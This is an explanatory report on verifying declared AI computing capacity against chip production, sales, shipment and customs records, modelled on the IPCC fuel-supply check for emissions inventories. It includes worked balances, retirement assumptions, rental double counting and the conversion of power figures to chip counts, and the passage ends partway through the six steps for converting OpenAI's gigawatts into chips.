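# Checking declared AI compute against chip production, sales and shipment records

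## How fuel supply is used to check reported emissions

AI developers and governments regularly announce how much computing capacity they have for training and running AI models. Companies may state this as a number of chips or as the power supply of their data centres, and outsiders mostly have to take the figure on trust. But the capacity comes from specialised chips made by a small number of companies, which leave records of what they produced, sold and shipped. Outsiders can use these records to investigate whether enough chips exist to support a declaration, or whether more exist than have been declared.

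Climate accounting already uses a check of this kind. Countries report their carbon dioxide (CO2) emissions under the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC), and they calculate most of the total from records of who burned which fuel. Because fuel has to come from a mine, a well or a port, the people who compile these inventories also estimate emissions from fuel supply alone and compare the two figures. They have done this since the 1990s, long enough to show when the check is reliable.

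### Two estimates of the same emissions

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science, writes the rules for national emissions inventories. Under its *sectoral approach*, compilers collect figures on the fuel used in each part of the economy, such as coal in power stations, petrol in cars and gas in home heating. They then convert each amount to CO2 and add everything up. The official national total comes from this estimate.

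The *reference approach* estimates a country's CO2 emissions without using data from fuel users. Compilers add up the fuel the country produced and imported, subtract what it exported or stored, and calculate how much CO2 the rest would release.

Fuel supply can be used to check reported emissions because carbon is conserved. As IPCC (2020) explained in a presentation on energy data, carbon that enters an economy as fuel either reaches the atmosphere or ends up somewhere else, such as in a stockpile, a plastic product or a heap of ash. A barrel of crude oil contains as much carbon as everything a refinery makes from it, so nobody has to trace the oil to particular cars. However, the reference approach gives only a total for each fuel and cannot show which sector burned it.

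*Approche de référence* (Treanton, Ibitoye and colleagues, 2006), the French edition of the relevant chapter of the IPCC's 2006 Guidelines, recommends that countries make both estimates and compare them. The extra work is modest because the supply statistics are fairly easy to get. The IPCC (2019) did not change this chapter when it refined the Guidelines, so the 2006 method still applies.

Treanton and colleagues add that the supply estimate is, in theory, an upper limit, because some of the carbon in fuel never burns when gas leaks from pipelines or oil products evaporate. Recorded combustion should therefore equal the supply figure or fall slightly below it, and a country that reports burning much more fuel than it obtained has an error in its records. A similar limit makes the idea attractive for AI chips, since nobody can run more of them than factories have made.

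### From tonnes of coal to tonnes of CO2

The calculation starts from a quantity called apparent consumption:

> Apparent consumption = production + imports − exports − international bunkers − stock change

International bunkers are the fuel that ships and aircraft take on for international journeys, and this fuel isn't counted in any country's total. Stock change is positive when stockpiles grow. The consumption is called "apparent" because it is calculated as what remains after the subtractions, rather than observed.

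Compilers work out apparent consumption for every fuel and then turn it into emissions:

> CO2 = sum over all fuels of [(apparent consumption × energy per unit × carbon per unit of energy) − excluded carbon] × fraction oxidised × 44/12

Treanton and colleagues divide this into five steps. Here they are for one fuel, coal, in an invented country with round numbers.

1. *Find apparent consumption in the original units.* The country's mines produced 40 million tonnes. It imported 15 million and exported 4 million, no coal went to international shipping, and stockpiles grew by 1 million. Apparent consumption is 40 + 15 − 4 − 0 − 1 = 50 million tonnes.
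2. *Convert to a common unit of energy.* Tonnes of coal and cubic metres of gas do not add up, but joules do. At 25 gigajoules per tonne, the coal holds 1,250 million gigajoules.
3. *Multiply by the carbon content.* At 26 kilograms of carbon per gigajoule, that comes to 32.5 million tonnes of carbon.
4. *Subtract the excluded carbon.* Some fuel does a job other than burning for energy. Chemical plants turn it into products, steelworks use coke to strip the oxygen from iron ore, and road builders lay bitumen. Suppose that steelworks took coal products holding 2.5 million tonnes of carbon. That leaves 30 million.
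5. *Allow for carbon that did not oxidise, and convert to CO2.* The default assumption is that all of it oxidised, so the factor is 1. A molecule of CO2 weighs 44/12 as much as the carbon atom inside it, which gives 110 million tonnes of CO2.

Suppose the sectoral approach, which adds up emissions from power stations, factories and homes, gives 100 million tonnes of CO2 from coal. The gap is then 10 million tonnes, or 10% of the sectoral figure. Using the same factors in reverse, this equals about 4.2 million tonnes of coal that entered the economy but no user reported burning.

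Entering the growth in stockpiles with the wrong sign raises apparent consumption from 50 to 52 million tonnes, a 4% error. Compilers can also count the same carbon twice. *Basic Emission Processes*, GHG Management Institute's training text for inventory compilers, tells them to ignore the production of secondary fuels such as petrol, because the carbon in petrol is already in the figure for crude oil. Chips can be double counted too, because one processor can appear in a foundry's output, in a packaging plant's output, and again in customs records as part of a finished server.

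Treanton and colleagues also point out a difficulty for countries that produce and export a lot of fuel. Their domestic supply is a small difference between two large numbers, so a small error in either number can greatly distort it. If a country mines 500 million tonnes of coal and exports 450 million, a 2% error in the mining figure is 10 million tonnes, a fifth of the 50 million left for domestic use. For chips, the main concern is Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced processors and keeps few of them.

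### What a gap triggers

The reference and sectoral estimates never match exactly. Treanton and colleagues say the gap is generally 5% or less of the carbon flows involved, and most of the causes they list are innocent. Gas escapes from distribution networks, factories build up stocks that the national statistics may not cover, and compilers record fuel for conversion as fuel for burning. The reference approach is also deliberately simplified, for example by leaving out the lubricating oil that two-stroke engines burn. They also list unreported consumption, which lowers the sectoral estimate.

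The older reporting tables required an explanation for any difference in CO2 above 2%, according to GHG Management Institute's *CRF Tables*. The threshold is now 5%, according to UNFCCC's (2023) training course for the experts who review inventories under the Paris Agreement. A country with a larger difference should investigate it and document the reasons.

The looser rule fits the quality of the data better. Treanton and colleagues put the uncertainty in the underlying quantities for a single fuel at around ±5% in countries with well-developed statistics and around ±10% elsewhere, so ordinary measurement error could easily produce a gap of 3%. They still want compilers to investigate small gaps if supply exceeds recorded use every year, since random errors would fall on both sides.

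When the supply estimate differs from the official one, the reviewers ask why. They look at each fuel separately, check that both estimates used the same values for energy and carbon content, examine the statistical differences in the national data, and consider whether some consumption went unrecorded. If the answers do not satisfy them, they write a recommendation. A gap does not lead to a penalty, and the supply estimate does not replace the official one.

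In one of the UNFCCC's worked examples, a country's apparent consumption exceeded its sectoral consumption by 21% for solid fuels, 21% for liquid fuels and 5% for gas. When asked, the country confirmed that its energy balance lacked consumption data from certain enterprises. The reviewers recommended that the country account for all fuel use and fill the gaps in the data in the meantime. The comparison had revealed fuel burning that users had not reported, and official emissions had probably been too low.

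In another exercise from the same course, a country's reference estimate was negative, 128% below its sectoral estimate. The compilers had excluded 98.6% of the country's crude oil, as if all of that oil had become lubricants and paraffin wax. Earlier reviewers had recommended that the country explain its gaps, but it hadn't, so the new team could only record the issue as unresolved. A supply check done this badly has no value as verification, and a country that chooses not to explain itself faces no consequence beyond embarrassment.

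### Errors that cancel

A small gap in the total can also hide larger gaps for individual fuels. GHG Management Institute's *Review Report for New Zealand (Example)* reproduces part of a UN review of that country's figures for 2004. New Zealand's sectoral estimate of CO2 was 1.4% below its supply-based reference estimate, within even the older threshold. By type of fuel, the differences were 0.9% for liquids, −4.4% for solids and 7.4% for gas. The reference estimate for coal was lower than the sectoral one, which offset part of the surplus in gas.

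The differences in energy were larger still, at 9.9% for liquids, 25.9% for solids and 35.8% for gas, and they did not offset one another because supply was always the higher figure. Some of this is probably fuel that industry used as a raw material, which counts as supply until compilers subtract it. The reporting tables have a separate column for that subtraction because it makes the comparison more accurate. New Zealand had given explanations, but the reviewers still wanted more work on reconciling the methods behind the fuel data. Anyone who had looked only at the 1.4% figure would have seen no reason to ask for this. Similarly, an estimate of all the AI chips in a country might match the declared total while overstating one vendor's chips and understating another's.

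US figures show that an estimate based on fuel supply can also fail as a ceiling on emissions. *Comparison Between the IPCC Reporting Framework and Country Practice* (Chen and Brauch, 2021) reports that the American reference estimate for 2018 was 1.6% lower than the sectoral one. Petroleum was 3.4% lower and coal 1.7% lower, while gas was 0.4% higher. In theory the reference estimate should be higher, since leaks and losses make supply exceed combustion. Chen and Brauch attribute the gap to the United States having put more effort into detailed data on the products people use than into the aggregate flows on which the reference approach depends. Supply does limit how much fuel can be burned, but compilers only have an estimate of supply, which can fall below the amount actually burned. Similarly, a chip count 2% below a developer's declaration would be poor grounds for accusing the developer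 of lying.

### China's coal

The errors in these cases are fairly small. The best-documented large error involves Chinese coal. In *The gigatonne gap in China's carbon dioxide inventories*, Guan, Liu and colleagues (2012) calculated the country's emissions for 1997 to 2010 twice, once from the national energy tables of the National Bureau of Statistics and once from the sum of the tables for 30 provinces. They used the IPCC's sectoral approach both times, so they were testing the data that the IPCC's two approaches rely on, not comparing the approaches.

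The bureau publishes both sets of tables, and in principle they should agree. For 2010, the national tables implied 7,693 million tonnes of CO2 and the provincial tables 9,084 million. The difference of 1.4 billion tonnes was 18% of the national figure and roughly equal to Japan's annual emissions. The gap had reached 10% in 2003, fallen to 5% the next year, and then widened again.

Guan and colleagues found that conversion factors could not fully explain the discrepancy. The bureau's official explanation was that the provinces and the centre used different factors to convert fuels into a standard unit of energy, but the physical tonnes differed even before conversion. The national tables showed 3,163 million tonnes of raw coal consumption and the provinces 3,910 million, a gap of 24%. Coal washing (cleaning the coal before use) accounted for 37% of the gap and manufacturing for another 37%.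 Crude oil, which a few large companies handle in China, differed by only about 3%.

Guan and colleagues attribute the gap to poor reporting by small firms and to political pressure. Small firms produced 31% of China's coal in 2009, but most small enterprises had neither the records nor the trained staff to report their energy use. Many of the small mines that the government had ordered shut reopened or moved. Local officials' careers depended on economic growth, so they tended to overstate output and then report enough energy use to match it. The national government's promise to improve energy efficiency by 20% between 2006 and 2010 created pressure in the opposite direction, and neither total was clearly correct.

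The same study contains a comparison closer to the reference approach. According to the provincial tables, the provinces consumed 3,512 million tonnes of raw coal in 2009 but had only 2,990 million tonnes available, including imports. Guan and colleagues think that small mines outside the official statistics may explain most of the 522-million-tonne gap, which would mean the supply figure was wrong. The comparison alone could show only that the two figures were inconsistent, not which one was wrong. Similarly, if a developer declares more chips than the supply records allow, an analyst will have to find out whether the claim is inflated or the records are incomplete.

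The bureau had revised its national energy data in 2005 and 2010 without resolving the conflict with the provincial figures. In 2015, after an economic census found small companies that the routine returns had missed, it raised its figures for national coal consumption by as much as 17% for some years, which brought them closer to the provincial ones. For more than a decade, anyone who relied on the national tables had therefore used coal figures that were far too low for the world's largest emitter, even though coal is shipped in bulk.

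The Chinese error rates do not apply directly to AI chips. Thousands of small mines can sell coal to thousands of small boilers, but no small workshop can make an advanced AI processor. In that respect, chips are more like China's oil than its coal. The incentives are more comparable, since officials overstated or understated coal figures depending on what they stood to gain, and a developer may likewise want to look bigger to investors or smaller to a regulator.

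### When both estimates draw on the same statistics

The reference and sectoral estimates are often not independent of each other, although IPCC documents describe them that way. In the UNFCCC's example of the country with the 21% gaps, both estimates used data from a single national energy balance. Treanton and colleagues note that compilers using the sectoral approach often work from figures for fuel supplied to consumers because they lack figures for fuel burned.

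The International Energy Agency (IEA), which publishes energy statistics for most of the world, defines its reference total as the sectoral total plus two items, one for losses and transformation of fuel and one for statistical differences (IEA, 2021). The two estimates are therefore not independent, and the gap between them is the amount by which the agency's energy data fail to balance. Comparing them reveals slips and misfiled quantities, but not anything missing from both sides of the balance.

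If unlicensed mines in the invented country sold another 5 million tonnes of coal a year to unlicensed brick kilns, the coal would be missing from the records of both production and use. Both estimates would be about 12 million tonnes of CO2 too low, and the gap between them would not change. A reviewer who saw close agreement might even trust the figures more.

The IPCC's *Frequently Asked Questions* distinguishes random error from bias. Compilers can quantify random error. They generally cannot quantify bias, such as a survey that misses a whole group of small plants, so they have to find it and remove it. If both estimates share a bias because they omit the same thing, comparing them will not reveal it, and finding it takes data compiled by someone else. In China, the contradiction emerged because provincial offices had compiled separate tables, and Guan and colleagues cite satellite observations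 as further evidence that the official statistics understated coal use.

Checking declared AI compute requires a supply figure from sources that do not depend on the declaration, such as the foundry, the vendor or a customs office. If an analyst estimates a company's chips partly from that company's announcements and then compares the estimate with another announcement, agreement is very weak evidence that the declaration is accurate. Even an independent supply figure will not reveal chips that are missing from both the declaration and the suppliers' or customs records.

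### AI chips and their route to the data centre

The IPCC's accounting methods cover manufactured equipment as well as fuel. Inventory compilers estimate emissions of the fluorinated gases in refrigerators by monitoring the production, imports, exports and use of the chemicals, and much of the gas stays inside the machines for years. AI chips are more like refrigerant than coal because they stay in service after delivery, so a balance for chips has to track a stock that builds up over time.

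An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor built for the arithmetic of AI models, which is mostly multiplying and adding very large tables of numbers. The best known are the graphics processing units (GPUs) from the American company Nvidia. Google designs its own, called TPUs, and the Chinese company Huawei designs the Ascend series.

Nvidia and Google design their processors but have them made by foundries, companies that manufacture chips for others, and mainly by TSMC in Taiwan. The foundry builds circuits on round silicon wafers and cuts each wafer into rectangular pieces called dies. To work as an AI chip, a processor die also needs a large amount of data stored close by. High-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked memory dies, holds this data. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all HBM.

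Advanced packaging combines the processor dies and memory stacks. In TSMC's version, called CoWoS, they sit side by side on a thin layer of silicon that connects them. The finished chips go to server assemblers such as Foxconn and Quanta, which build them into servers, commonly eight to each, along with ordinary processors and networking equipment. The servers then go to a data centre, whose owner may use them or rent them out. Nearly every handover produces a written record, such as a wafer count, an invoice or a customs form.

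These chips differ enormously in power, so simply counting them is like adding tonnes of coal to cubic metres of gas. Analysts need a common unit, as inventory compilers do in their second step. The usual one is the H100-equivalent (H100e), named after a chip Nvidia released in 2022. To convert another chip, they divide its peak speed by the H100's, which is 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, a low-precision format that suits much AI work. Nvidia's older A100 has a peak speed of 624 trillion, so it counts as 0.32 of an H100, and a company with 100,000 A100s has about 32,000 H100e.

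Peak speed is a crude measure of what a chip can do. Nvidia designed the H20 for the Chinese market, under American export limits, and its peak speed of 296 trillion operations per second makes it count as only 0.15 of an H100. But it has more memory than the standard H100 and moves data in and out of that memory faster. Both matter a good deal when a chip is running a finished model, so a data centre full of H20s can serve more users than its total in H100e suggests.

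## The balance equation for AI chips and what it can bound

Two changes turn the fuel calculation into one for chips. The analyst starts from the chips already in service, and subtracts those that have broken or that their owners have switched off for good. For one generation of chip in one country over one year, the balance is:

> Closing stock = opening stock + production + imports − exports − growth in unsold inventory − retirements

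The analyst repeats this for every generation, converts each closing stock to H100-equivalents and adds up the results:

> Total stock in H100e = sum over all generations of (closing stock × H100e per chip)

Most of the terms have a counterpart in the fuel calculation:

| Chip term | What it counts | Closest fuel term |
|---|---|---|
| Opening stock | Chips in service at the start of the year | None |
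| Production | Finished chips made in the country | Production |
| Imports and exports | Chips that cross the border, alone or inside servers | Imports and exports |
| Growth in unsold inventory | Finished chips that vendors have added to their warehouses | Stock change |
| Retirements | Chips that left service during the year | None, since fuel is gone once it burns |
| H100e per chip | Peak speed relative to an H100 | Energy and carbon content |

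International bunkers have no counterpart worth tracking, but excluded carbon, such as the fuel that ends up in plastics, corresponds to AI chips that do other work. For example, AMD designed its MI300A mainly for scientific computing, and about 44,500 of them went into El Capitan, an American government supercomputer, according to Epoch AI, the research group behind most public estimates of AI chip numbers. To count only the capacity available for AI, an analyst could subtract these chips, which would remove roughly 44,000 H100e.

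Cambricon, a Chinese chip designer, shows why the balance equation needs an inventory term. Its annual report for 2025 gives 127,673 units made and 117,436 sold, so an analyst who used production to estimate how many chips reached customers would overestimate by about 9%. For 2024, the growth rates in the same report imply about 25,000 made and 39,000 sold, so the company was apparently selling from stock. Both years' figures include small chips for devices as well as data-centre accelerators.

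### A worked example

This example uses an invented country that makes a few AI chips and imports most of them. The old chip is worth 1 H100e, and the new one, which arrives in the second year, is worth 2.5. All quantities are in thousands.

| | Year 1, old chip | Year 2, old chip | Year 2, new chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening stock | 100 | 200 | 0 |
| + Production | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| + Imports | 100 | 20 | 160 |
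| − Exports | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| − Growth in unsold inventory | 5 | −5 | 10 |
| − Retirements | 5 | 15 | 0 |
| = Closing stock | 200 | 200 | 160 |
| Closing stock in H100e | 200 | 200 | 400 |

The country has 200,000 H100e at the end of the first year and 600,000 at the end of the second. Its data-centre owners declare 540,000. The residual (the stock implied by supply minus the declared stock) is 60,000 H100e, or 10% of the supply figure.

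Counting each chip generation separately helps explain the residual. If the owners listed 200,000 old chips and 136,000 new ones, the old chips match exactly and the whole residual is 24,000 new chips. Some could still be in crates, since about 40,000 new chips arrived in the last three months if imports were even through the year. Or a company may have bought 24,000 chips and not declared them. The balance can't distinguish these explanations, but an inspector would know to look for new chips.

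### Errors that stay in the stock

If an analyst misses an AI chip, every later count will also omit it until it is retired, because the chip keeps working. In emissions accounting, by contrast, missing a shipload of coal in 2024 makes the 2024 figure wrong but doesn't affect the 2025 figure.

Suppose the analyst had overlooked 20,000 old chips in the invented country, so the true opening stock was 120,000. The count would be 17% too low at the start, 9% too low a year later and 3% too low a year after that. The same 20,000 chips are missing throughout, and the percentage falls only because the country keeps buying more.

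The world's stock of AI computing capacity seems to be growing by a factor of 2.5 to 3.3 a year. The upper figure is Epoch AI's estimate of annual growth since 2022, which has a 90% interval of 2.7 to 4.1. Epoch AI fitted that trend to quarterly sales, but the stock grows at the same rate as sales only if sales growth is steady, and it hasn't been. In October 2026, Epoch AI put growth in quarterly additions at about 2.5 times a year since 2024, down from roughly 6 times in 2023. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the stock itself tripled in 2025. All of these figures rest on Epoch AI's own model of chip sales.

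If the stock grows 2.5-fold a year, a one-off error equal to 10% of the stock falls to 4% of it after one year, 1.6% after two and 0.6% after three. If the stock grows 3.3-fold a year, the error's share falls to 3%, 0.9% and 0.3%.

Growth in the chip stock doesn't make a repeated error proportionally smaller. If customs records miss a tenth of the chips entering a country every year, the count stays a tenth too low, and the number of missing chips grows as fast as the stock. A hidden cluster of 100,000 H100e can also do as much work for its owner in 2027 as it could in 2025, even if it has become a negligible share of the world total.

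### How long chips last

Retirements have the weakest evidence of any term in the balance, because owners don't publish lists of the chips they scrap. A chip may be retired because it breaks or because it becomes too expensive to run. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* describes the second case, in which an H100 that still works is worth almost nothing because its electricity and cooling cost more than the market pays for its output.

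Claims about chip lifetimes vary widely. TrendForce's *Datacenter GPUs May Have an Astonishingly Short Lifespan* (2024) relays an unnamed Alphabet architect's view that a heavily used GPU lasts one to three years. In a 2025 SpaceDaily news report, critics of the industry's accounting said two or three years was realistic, while Nvidia defended four to six. Goedecke, in *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*, collects evidence for longer lives. Google has said it runs eight-year-old TPUs at full utilisation, and the head of Amazon's cloud business said in February 2026 that it had never retired an A100 server. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's Summit supercomputer ran more than 27,000 Nvidia GPUs from 2018 to 2024, and Goedecke found no sign that the laboratory had to replace them all.

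None of this is very good evidence. The architect is anonymous, and chip sellers and cloud companies have a financial interest in long chip lifetimes, which let owners spread the cost of the hardware over more years. Accounting schedules are also a poor guide, because a company can change them without changing its hardware. Amazon moved its servers from a three-year schedule to a four-year one in 2020, according to SiliconANGLE's *Resetting GPU depreciation* (2025).

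The most detailed failure records come from Titan, a supercomputer that Oak Ridge ran from 2012 to 2019, but researchers have drawn very different failure rates from them. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, converts an average of 2.8 years before failure into a depreciation rate of 0.3 a year (1 divided by 2.8 is closer to 0.36). *SSH-Net* (2026) uses a cleaned set of 19,319 Titan GPUs, of which 1,127 had one type of first failure and 3,093 another, a total of 22% in nearly seven years. At a failure rate of 30% a year, about nine in ten would have failed in that time.

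The lower figure probably understates losses. *A Spatially Correlated Competing Risks Time-to-Event Model for Supercomputer GPU Failure Data* (2023) uses records of more than 30,000 GPUs from Titan, which held 18,688 at a time, so its operators seem to have replaced more than 11,000. GPUs at the top of a cabinet failed sooner than those at the bottom, where the cold air came in, so a failure rate from one building may not apply to another. For newer hardware, a Meta study cited in the SpaceDaily report found an annual failure rate of 9%. Some failed chips can be repaired, which would lower the retirement rate, while retiring working chips for economic reasons would raise it.

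The table below shows how much the choice matters. It assumes that sales have grown steadily for many years and that the latest year's chips are all still in service. Each entry is the share of all computing capacity ever sold that is still in service.

| Retirement assumption | Sales grow 2.5 times a year | Sales grow 3.3 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| No chip ever retires | 100% | 100% |
| 9% of older chips retire each year | 94% | 96% |
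| 30% of older chips retire each year | 83% | 88% |
| Every chip retires after three years | 94% | 97% |

Epoch AI leaves retirements out of its totals and calls their effect negligible. That is roughly right if Meta's failure rate is typical, or if chips work for three years and then stop. At *GATE*'s rate, the stock would be 12% to 17% smaller. For comparison, gaps of more than 5% in a fuel inventory have to be explained.

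Sales estimates support Epoch AI's view for the oldest chips. It estimates that Nvidia sold about 900,000 A100s in 2022 and 2023, equivalent to about 280,000 H100e. If owners had scrapped all of these chips by the end of 2025, the world total of about 20 million H100e would have fallen by 1.4%.

The retirement assumption matters more for a country that can no longer buy many new chips. If its purchases grew by only 30% a year, chips more than three years old would make up 46% of everything it had bought, so the assumption could change the estimate by almost half.

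Leaving out retirements always makes the estimated stock of chips too high. The estimate can still serve as an upper limit on declarations, but an analyst who used it to search for undeclared chips would be looking for some chips that their owners discarded years ago.

### Chips owned, chips installed, chips used and operations performed

Companies and governments use the word "compute" for at least four quantities. Chip supply limits all of them, but some much more tightly than others.

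The number of chips owned is closest to the supply records, since a vendor knows whom it invoiced. Working out who owns the chips still takes some guesswork because, as Epoch AI explains, vendors often book revenue when they deliver to a server assembler, which then sells the finished machine to someone else.

Installed chips are those running in a data centre. Of the roughly 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025, Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million were running if installation takes three months, and about 12 million if it takes six. A three-month delay thus removes a fifth of the stock, more than even *GATE*'s retirement rate does. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, reported an installation time of about three months in May 2025 and had cut it to weeks by late that year. Some installed chips are also spares. *Story of Two GPUs* (2025), a study of failures in the Delta system,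 projects that to cope with breakdowns, large clusters would need 5% to 20% more hardware than their workload requires.

A developer can use far more or far fewer chips than its company owns. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used about 1.7 million H100e at the end of 2025 and owned very little of it. Google owned about 5 million, but its AI lab, Google DeepMind, used about 1.6 million, with a 90% interval of 1.0 to 2.5 million. Google rents out much of the rest or uses it for other products.

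Operations performed are the amount of calculation the chips have done:

> Operations = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

If 100,000 H100s average 40% of their peak 8-bit speed for 90 days, they perform about 6 × 10^26 operations. An outsider can use supply records to limit the number of chips, and the manufacturer publishes the peak speed, but the outsider cannot determine the utilisation from either. They can only assume 100%, which gives a ceiling of 1.5 × 10^27, two and a half times the true figure. Peak speed usually doubles when the numbers have half as many bits, so a developer that counted 4-bit operations on chips built for them could truthfully declare a total above this ceiling.

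Worldwide, developers can't use more chips than data centres have installed, and data centres can't install more than vendors have delivered. A global supply total therefore caps the number of chips delivered, installed and used. It also caps the number of operations if the analyst assumes full utilisation. Applying the cap to a single developer requires more information.

### Overclaims and underclaims

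The argument that a developer has declared too much compute has four premises:

1. Every working AI chip came out of a factory.
2. The top of the supply estimate includes every chip that the developer could have had on the date in question.
3. The declaration and the estimate use the same unit and count the same thing, such as chips owned or chips used.
4. The declared figure is higher than the top of the estimate.

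If all four premises hold, the analyst can conclude that the declaration is too high without knowing what anyone else owns. The premise most likely to fail is that the estimate includes every available chip, since supply records can be incomplete, as China's coal records were.

The cap can also be very loose. OpenAI's 1.7 million H100e were less than a tenth of all those sold, so it could have declared five times as many without exceeding the world total. If a company buys its own chips, records of sales to it give a tighter limit. Collecting declarations from many holders also helps, because a large enough exaggeration by one company would push the sum above the world total, even if each figure looked plausible on its own.

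To show that a developer has declared too little, the analyst has to know how many chips everyone else has:

> Developer's stock = total stock − stock held by everyone else

The public data are not nearly good enough for this. Epoch AI puts a significant minority of the world's AI chips in an "Other" category that includes small cloud companies, government-backed projects, research labs and businesses that buy their own hardware. Its *AI data centers* database covered an estimated 44% of global AI compute, across 86 sites, by September 2026.

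A supply total can't distinguish an undeclared chip at a large developer from a chip at an unlisted university. In the invented country, a developer could be hiding all of the missing 60,000 H100e, or fifty small firms that nobody surveyed could own them. A developer hiding chips wouldn't need to forge any records, because the unlisted owners would provide an innocent explanation for the gap.

### Developers that rent, states that host and companies that make their own chips

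OpenAI rents nearly all its computing capacity, mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave. A balance of its own chip purchases would be close to zero, so an analyst couldn't use it to check whether OpenAI's declaration was honest. Analysts can use supply records to bound how many chips those cloud companies own, but they would need the rental contracts to see how much of that capacity OpenAI had.

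Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) avoids this problem by starting from the electrical capacity that OpenAI disclosed, so the result can't be used to check that disclosure. A second estimate, based on reported spending on cloud services, gives 1.64 million H100e, compared with 1.74 million from the capacity-based estimate. The agreement is encouraging, but neither method counts the chips delivered for OpenAI's use.

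Renting also makes double counting easy. In 2026, xAI agreed to rent its entire Colossus 1 data centre, with about 300,000 H100e, to Anthropic. If xAI declares the chips as owned and Anthropic declares them as used, adding the two figures overstates the total by about 300,000 H100e, even though both declarations are true. Underclaiming is even easier, because if a developer declares only half the chips it rents, the cloud company's total doesn't change and a balance of owned chips will show no residual.

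Chips in a state that hosts foreign clouds may serve people elsewhere. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) notes that a supercomputer's location does not determine who uses it, since customers can reach many of these systems remotely. Suppose a state has imported 400,000 H100e, of which an American cloud company owns 350,000 and domestic organisations own 50,000. Customs records could support a declaration that 400,000 are on its territory, but they would support the same number equally well if the government called it "national AI capacity". If the government declared only the 50,000, it would appear to be hiding 350,000 unless everyone had agreed to count by ownership.

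Analysts have to settle that rule before they compare any figures. Epoch AI's ownership data group chips by the company that owns them and don't track which country the chips are in, so the figures can't be compared directly with customs data. Its total for China also excludes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

Google and Amazon design chips for their own use, so there may be no ordinary sale from a chip vendor to an outside customer. Google buys its TPUs through Broadcom, an American chip company that handles their production, so Broadcom's accounts provide some evidence. Amazon's chips are harder to count. Epoch AI first estimated that Amazon had about 2.5 million Trainium2 chips, roughly 1.8 times the 1.4 million that the company later disclosed. With the first estimate as a supply ceiling, Amazon could have greatly overstated its stock without being detected. Epoch AI now relies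 mainly on Amazon's own figure, which is sensible for estimating the stock but cannot verify Amazon's claims.

Chips made for one company do make underclaiming easier to detect. If Google keeps every TPU, the missing chips can't belong to an unlisted owner when its declared stock falls short of production, so a good production record would show directly whether the declaration was too low. This check would cover much of Google's capacity. Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* attributes around a quarter of all the compute sold since 2022 to Google, about three quarters of it from TPUs. But Google and Broadcom planned to start selling TPUs to outside customers such as Anthropic in 2026, and once they do, an analyst will have to trace those chips as well.

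## What developers and states declare, and how it converts to chips

Most declarations are not in chips, so an analyst has to put a declaration and a chip balance in the same unit before comparing them. AI developers usually state their compute in electrical power or money, governments state theirs in operations per second, and regulators ask about the number of operations in a training run.

| Unit | Example | What an analyst must know or assume |
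|---|---|---|
| Electrical power | OpenAI used 1.9 gigawatts (GW) at the end of 2025 | Which chips drew the power, and what else did |
| Chip count | SpaceX has 110,000 Nvidia GB200s in one phase of a data centre | Very little, if the owner names the model |
| Money | OpenAI planned to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026 | The price per chip-hour, and how spending grew during the year |
| Share of a total | Google gave about half of its "ML compute" to its cloud business in 2025 | The total, and what the share measures |
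| Exaflops | China had 2,592 exaflops in September 2026 | How many bits each number has |
| Training operations | A model took 10^26 operations to train | How long training lasted, and how busy the chips were |

### Company statements and securities filings

OpenAI's power figures are unusually useful because they form a series: 0.2 GW at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. Other statements are harder to use. Epoch AI points out that Google's finance chief did not specify whether the half that went to the cloud business was measured in power, dollars or computing capacity. Mark Zuckerberg promised Meta's AI lab "by far the greatest compute per researcher", but converting that to chips would require knowing whom Meta counts as a researcher.

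Securities filings are more credible, because a company can face legal action for misleading investors. SpaceX, which bought the AI developer xAI, filed a prospectus in May 2026 stating that its two Colossus data centres together provide about 1.0 GW. The prospectus also gives the growth in xAI's spending on "infrastructure and cloud computing", but that category covers both chip rental and the upkeep of SpaceX's own buildings, so Epoch AI could only infer that xAI rented between 30,000 and 120,000 H100e at the end of 2025.

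Nvidia's annual report for the year to January 2026 mentions "one AI research and deployment company" that accounted for a meaningful amount of its revenue by buying cloud services from Nvidia's customers. This is almost certainly OpenAI, which describes itself in those words. Nvidia gave no percentage, so the disclosure confirms that OpenAI is a big user but doesn't show how big.

### What regulators ask for

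The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document the computational resources they used for training, such as the number of operations, and how long training took. The EU's AI Office can request this documentation, but the public cannot see it. Developers must also notify the European Commission when a model's training passes 10^25 operations, above which the Act presumes the model poses "systemic risk".

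The Model Documentation Form in the EU's voluntary 2025 code of practice is more useful for counting chips. Developers use it to report the number of training operations to at least two significant figures, and training time in both calendar days and hardware days (one chip working for one day). Dividing hardware days by calendar days gives the average number of chips in use. If a developer reported 1.5 million H100-days over 90 calendar days, the training used about 17,000 H100s on average.

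In the United States, President Biden's executive order of October 2023 covered computing capacity as well as training. Companies had to report any computing cluster that could perform more than 10^20 operations per second, along with its location. That threshold equals about 50,000 H100s at their 8-bit speed, or 100,000 at their 16-bit speed. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. California's frontier AI law of 2025 applies to developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, but it does not require them to publish how many operations they used.

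Even a perfect record of a developer's training operations would reveal little about its total capacity. About 16,000 H100s running at 40% of their peak 8-bit speed can perform 10^26 operations in 90 days. OpenAI had roughly a hundred times that capacity at the end of 2025 and used much of it for research and serving customers.

### From OpenAI's gigawatts to chips

Epoch AI converts OpenAI's 1.9 GW into chip counts in six steps, working out how much power the computing equipment drew and then how many chips of each kind would draw that much.

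1. *Allow for rounding.* OpenAI gave one decimal place, so the true figure could be up to 50 megawatts (MW) higher or lower than 1,900 MW.
2. *Settle what the power figure covers.* A data centre's gross power includes cooling and other building loads, while its IT power covers only the computing equipment. Epoch AI gives a 90% probability that OpenAI meant IT power. If it meant gross power, the IT power is lower by a factor of 1.1 to 1.7. The median adjustment is 0.99.
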